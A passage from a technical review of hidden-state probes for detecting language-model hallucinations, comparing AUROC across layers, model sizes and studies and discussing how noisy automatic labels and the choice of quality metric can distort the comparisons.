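The AUROC rises until 80% or 85% of the way through the model. If the AUROC at the middle layer is between those at 40% and 60%, using that layer would lower AUROC by roughly 0.02 to 0.10. Mrykhin and Malykh also found that probes on a 32-billion-parameter model peaked in late layers. The table stops at 85%, so it doesn't show whether performance drops in the final layers. It also doesn't show where MD would work best.

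Hallucinations aren't always easier to detect in larger models. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on HaluBench, SAPLMA's AUROC rose from 0.82 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.91 with the 70-billion-parameter one. But on the seven datasets that Li and colleagues tested with models of the same two sizes, its average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it by cross-validation and Li and colleagues used the last layer.

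Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested twelve models, including two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are smaller models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. On HaluBench, SAPLMA scored 0.79 on the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.87 on the 70-billion one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer. A model may try a wrong answer and then correct it, so an average over all tokens could flag a response that ends correctly. Scoring only the final answer would avoid this, but could miss signs of uncertainty in the reasoning.

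Nearly all of these results also depend on automatic labels, such as AlignScore, ROUGE-L or another model's judgement. Alansari and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 180 answers. If about 9% of labels were wrong at random, and right and wrong answers were equally common, a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as about 0.70. Random mistakes would affect every layer in the same way, but mistakes related to length or wording could favour particular layers or positions.

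The choice of quality measure can reverse a comparison. On the same held-out SamSum summaries, sequence probability beat SATRMD+MSP by 0.24 PRR with ROUGE-L grades but lost by 0.10 with AlignScore grades. A ranking of layers or positions could reverse in the same way.
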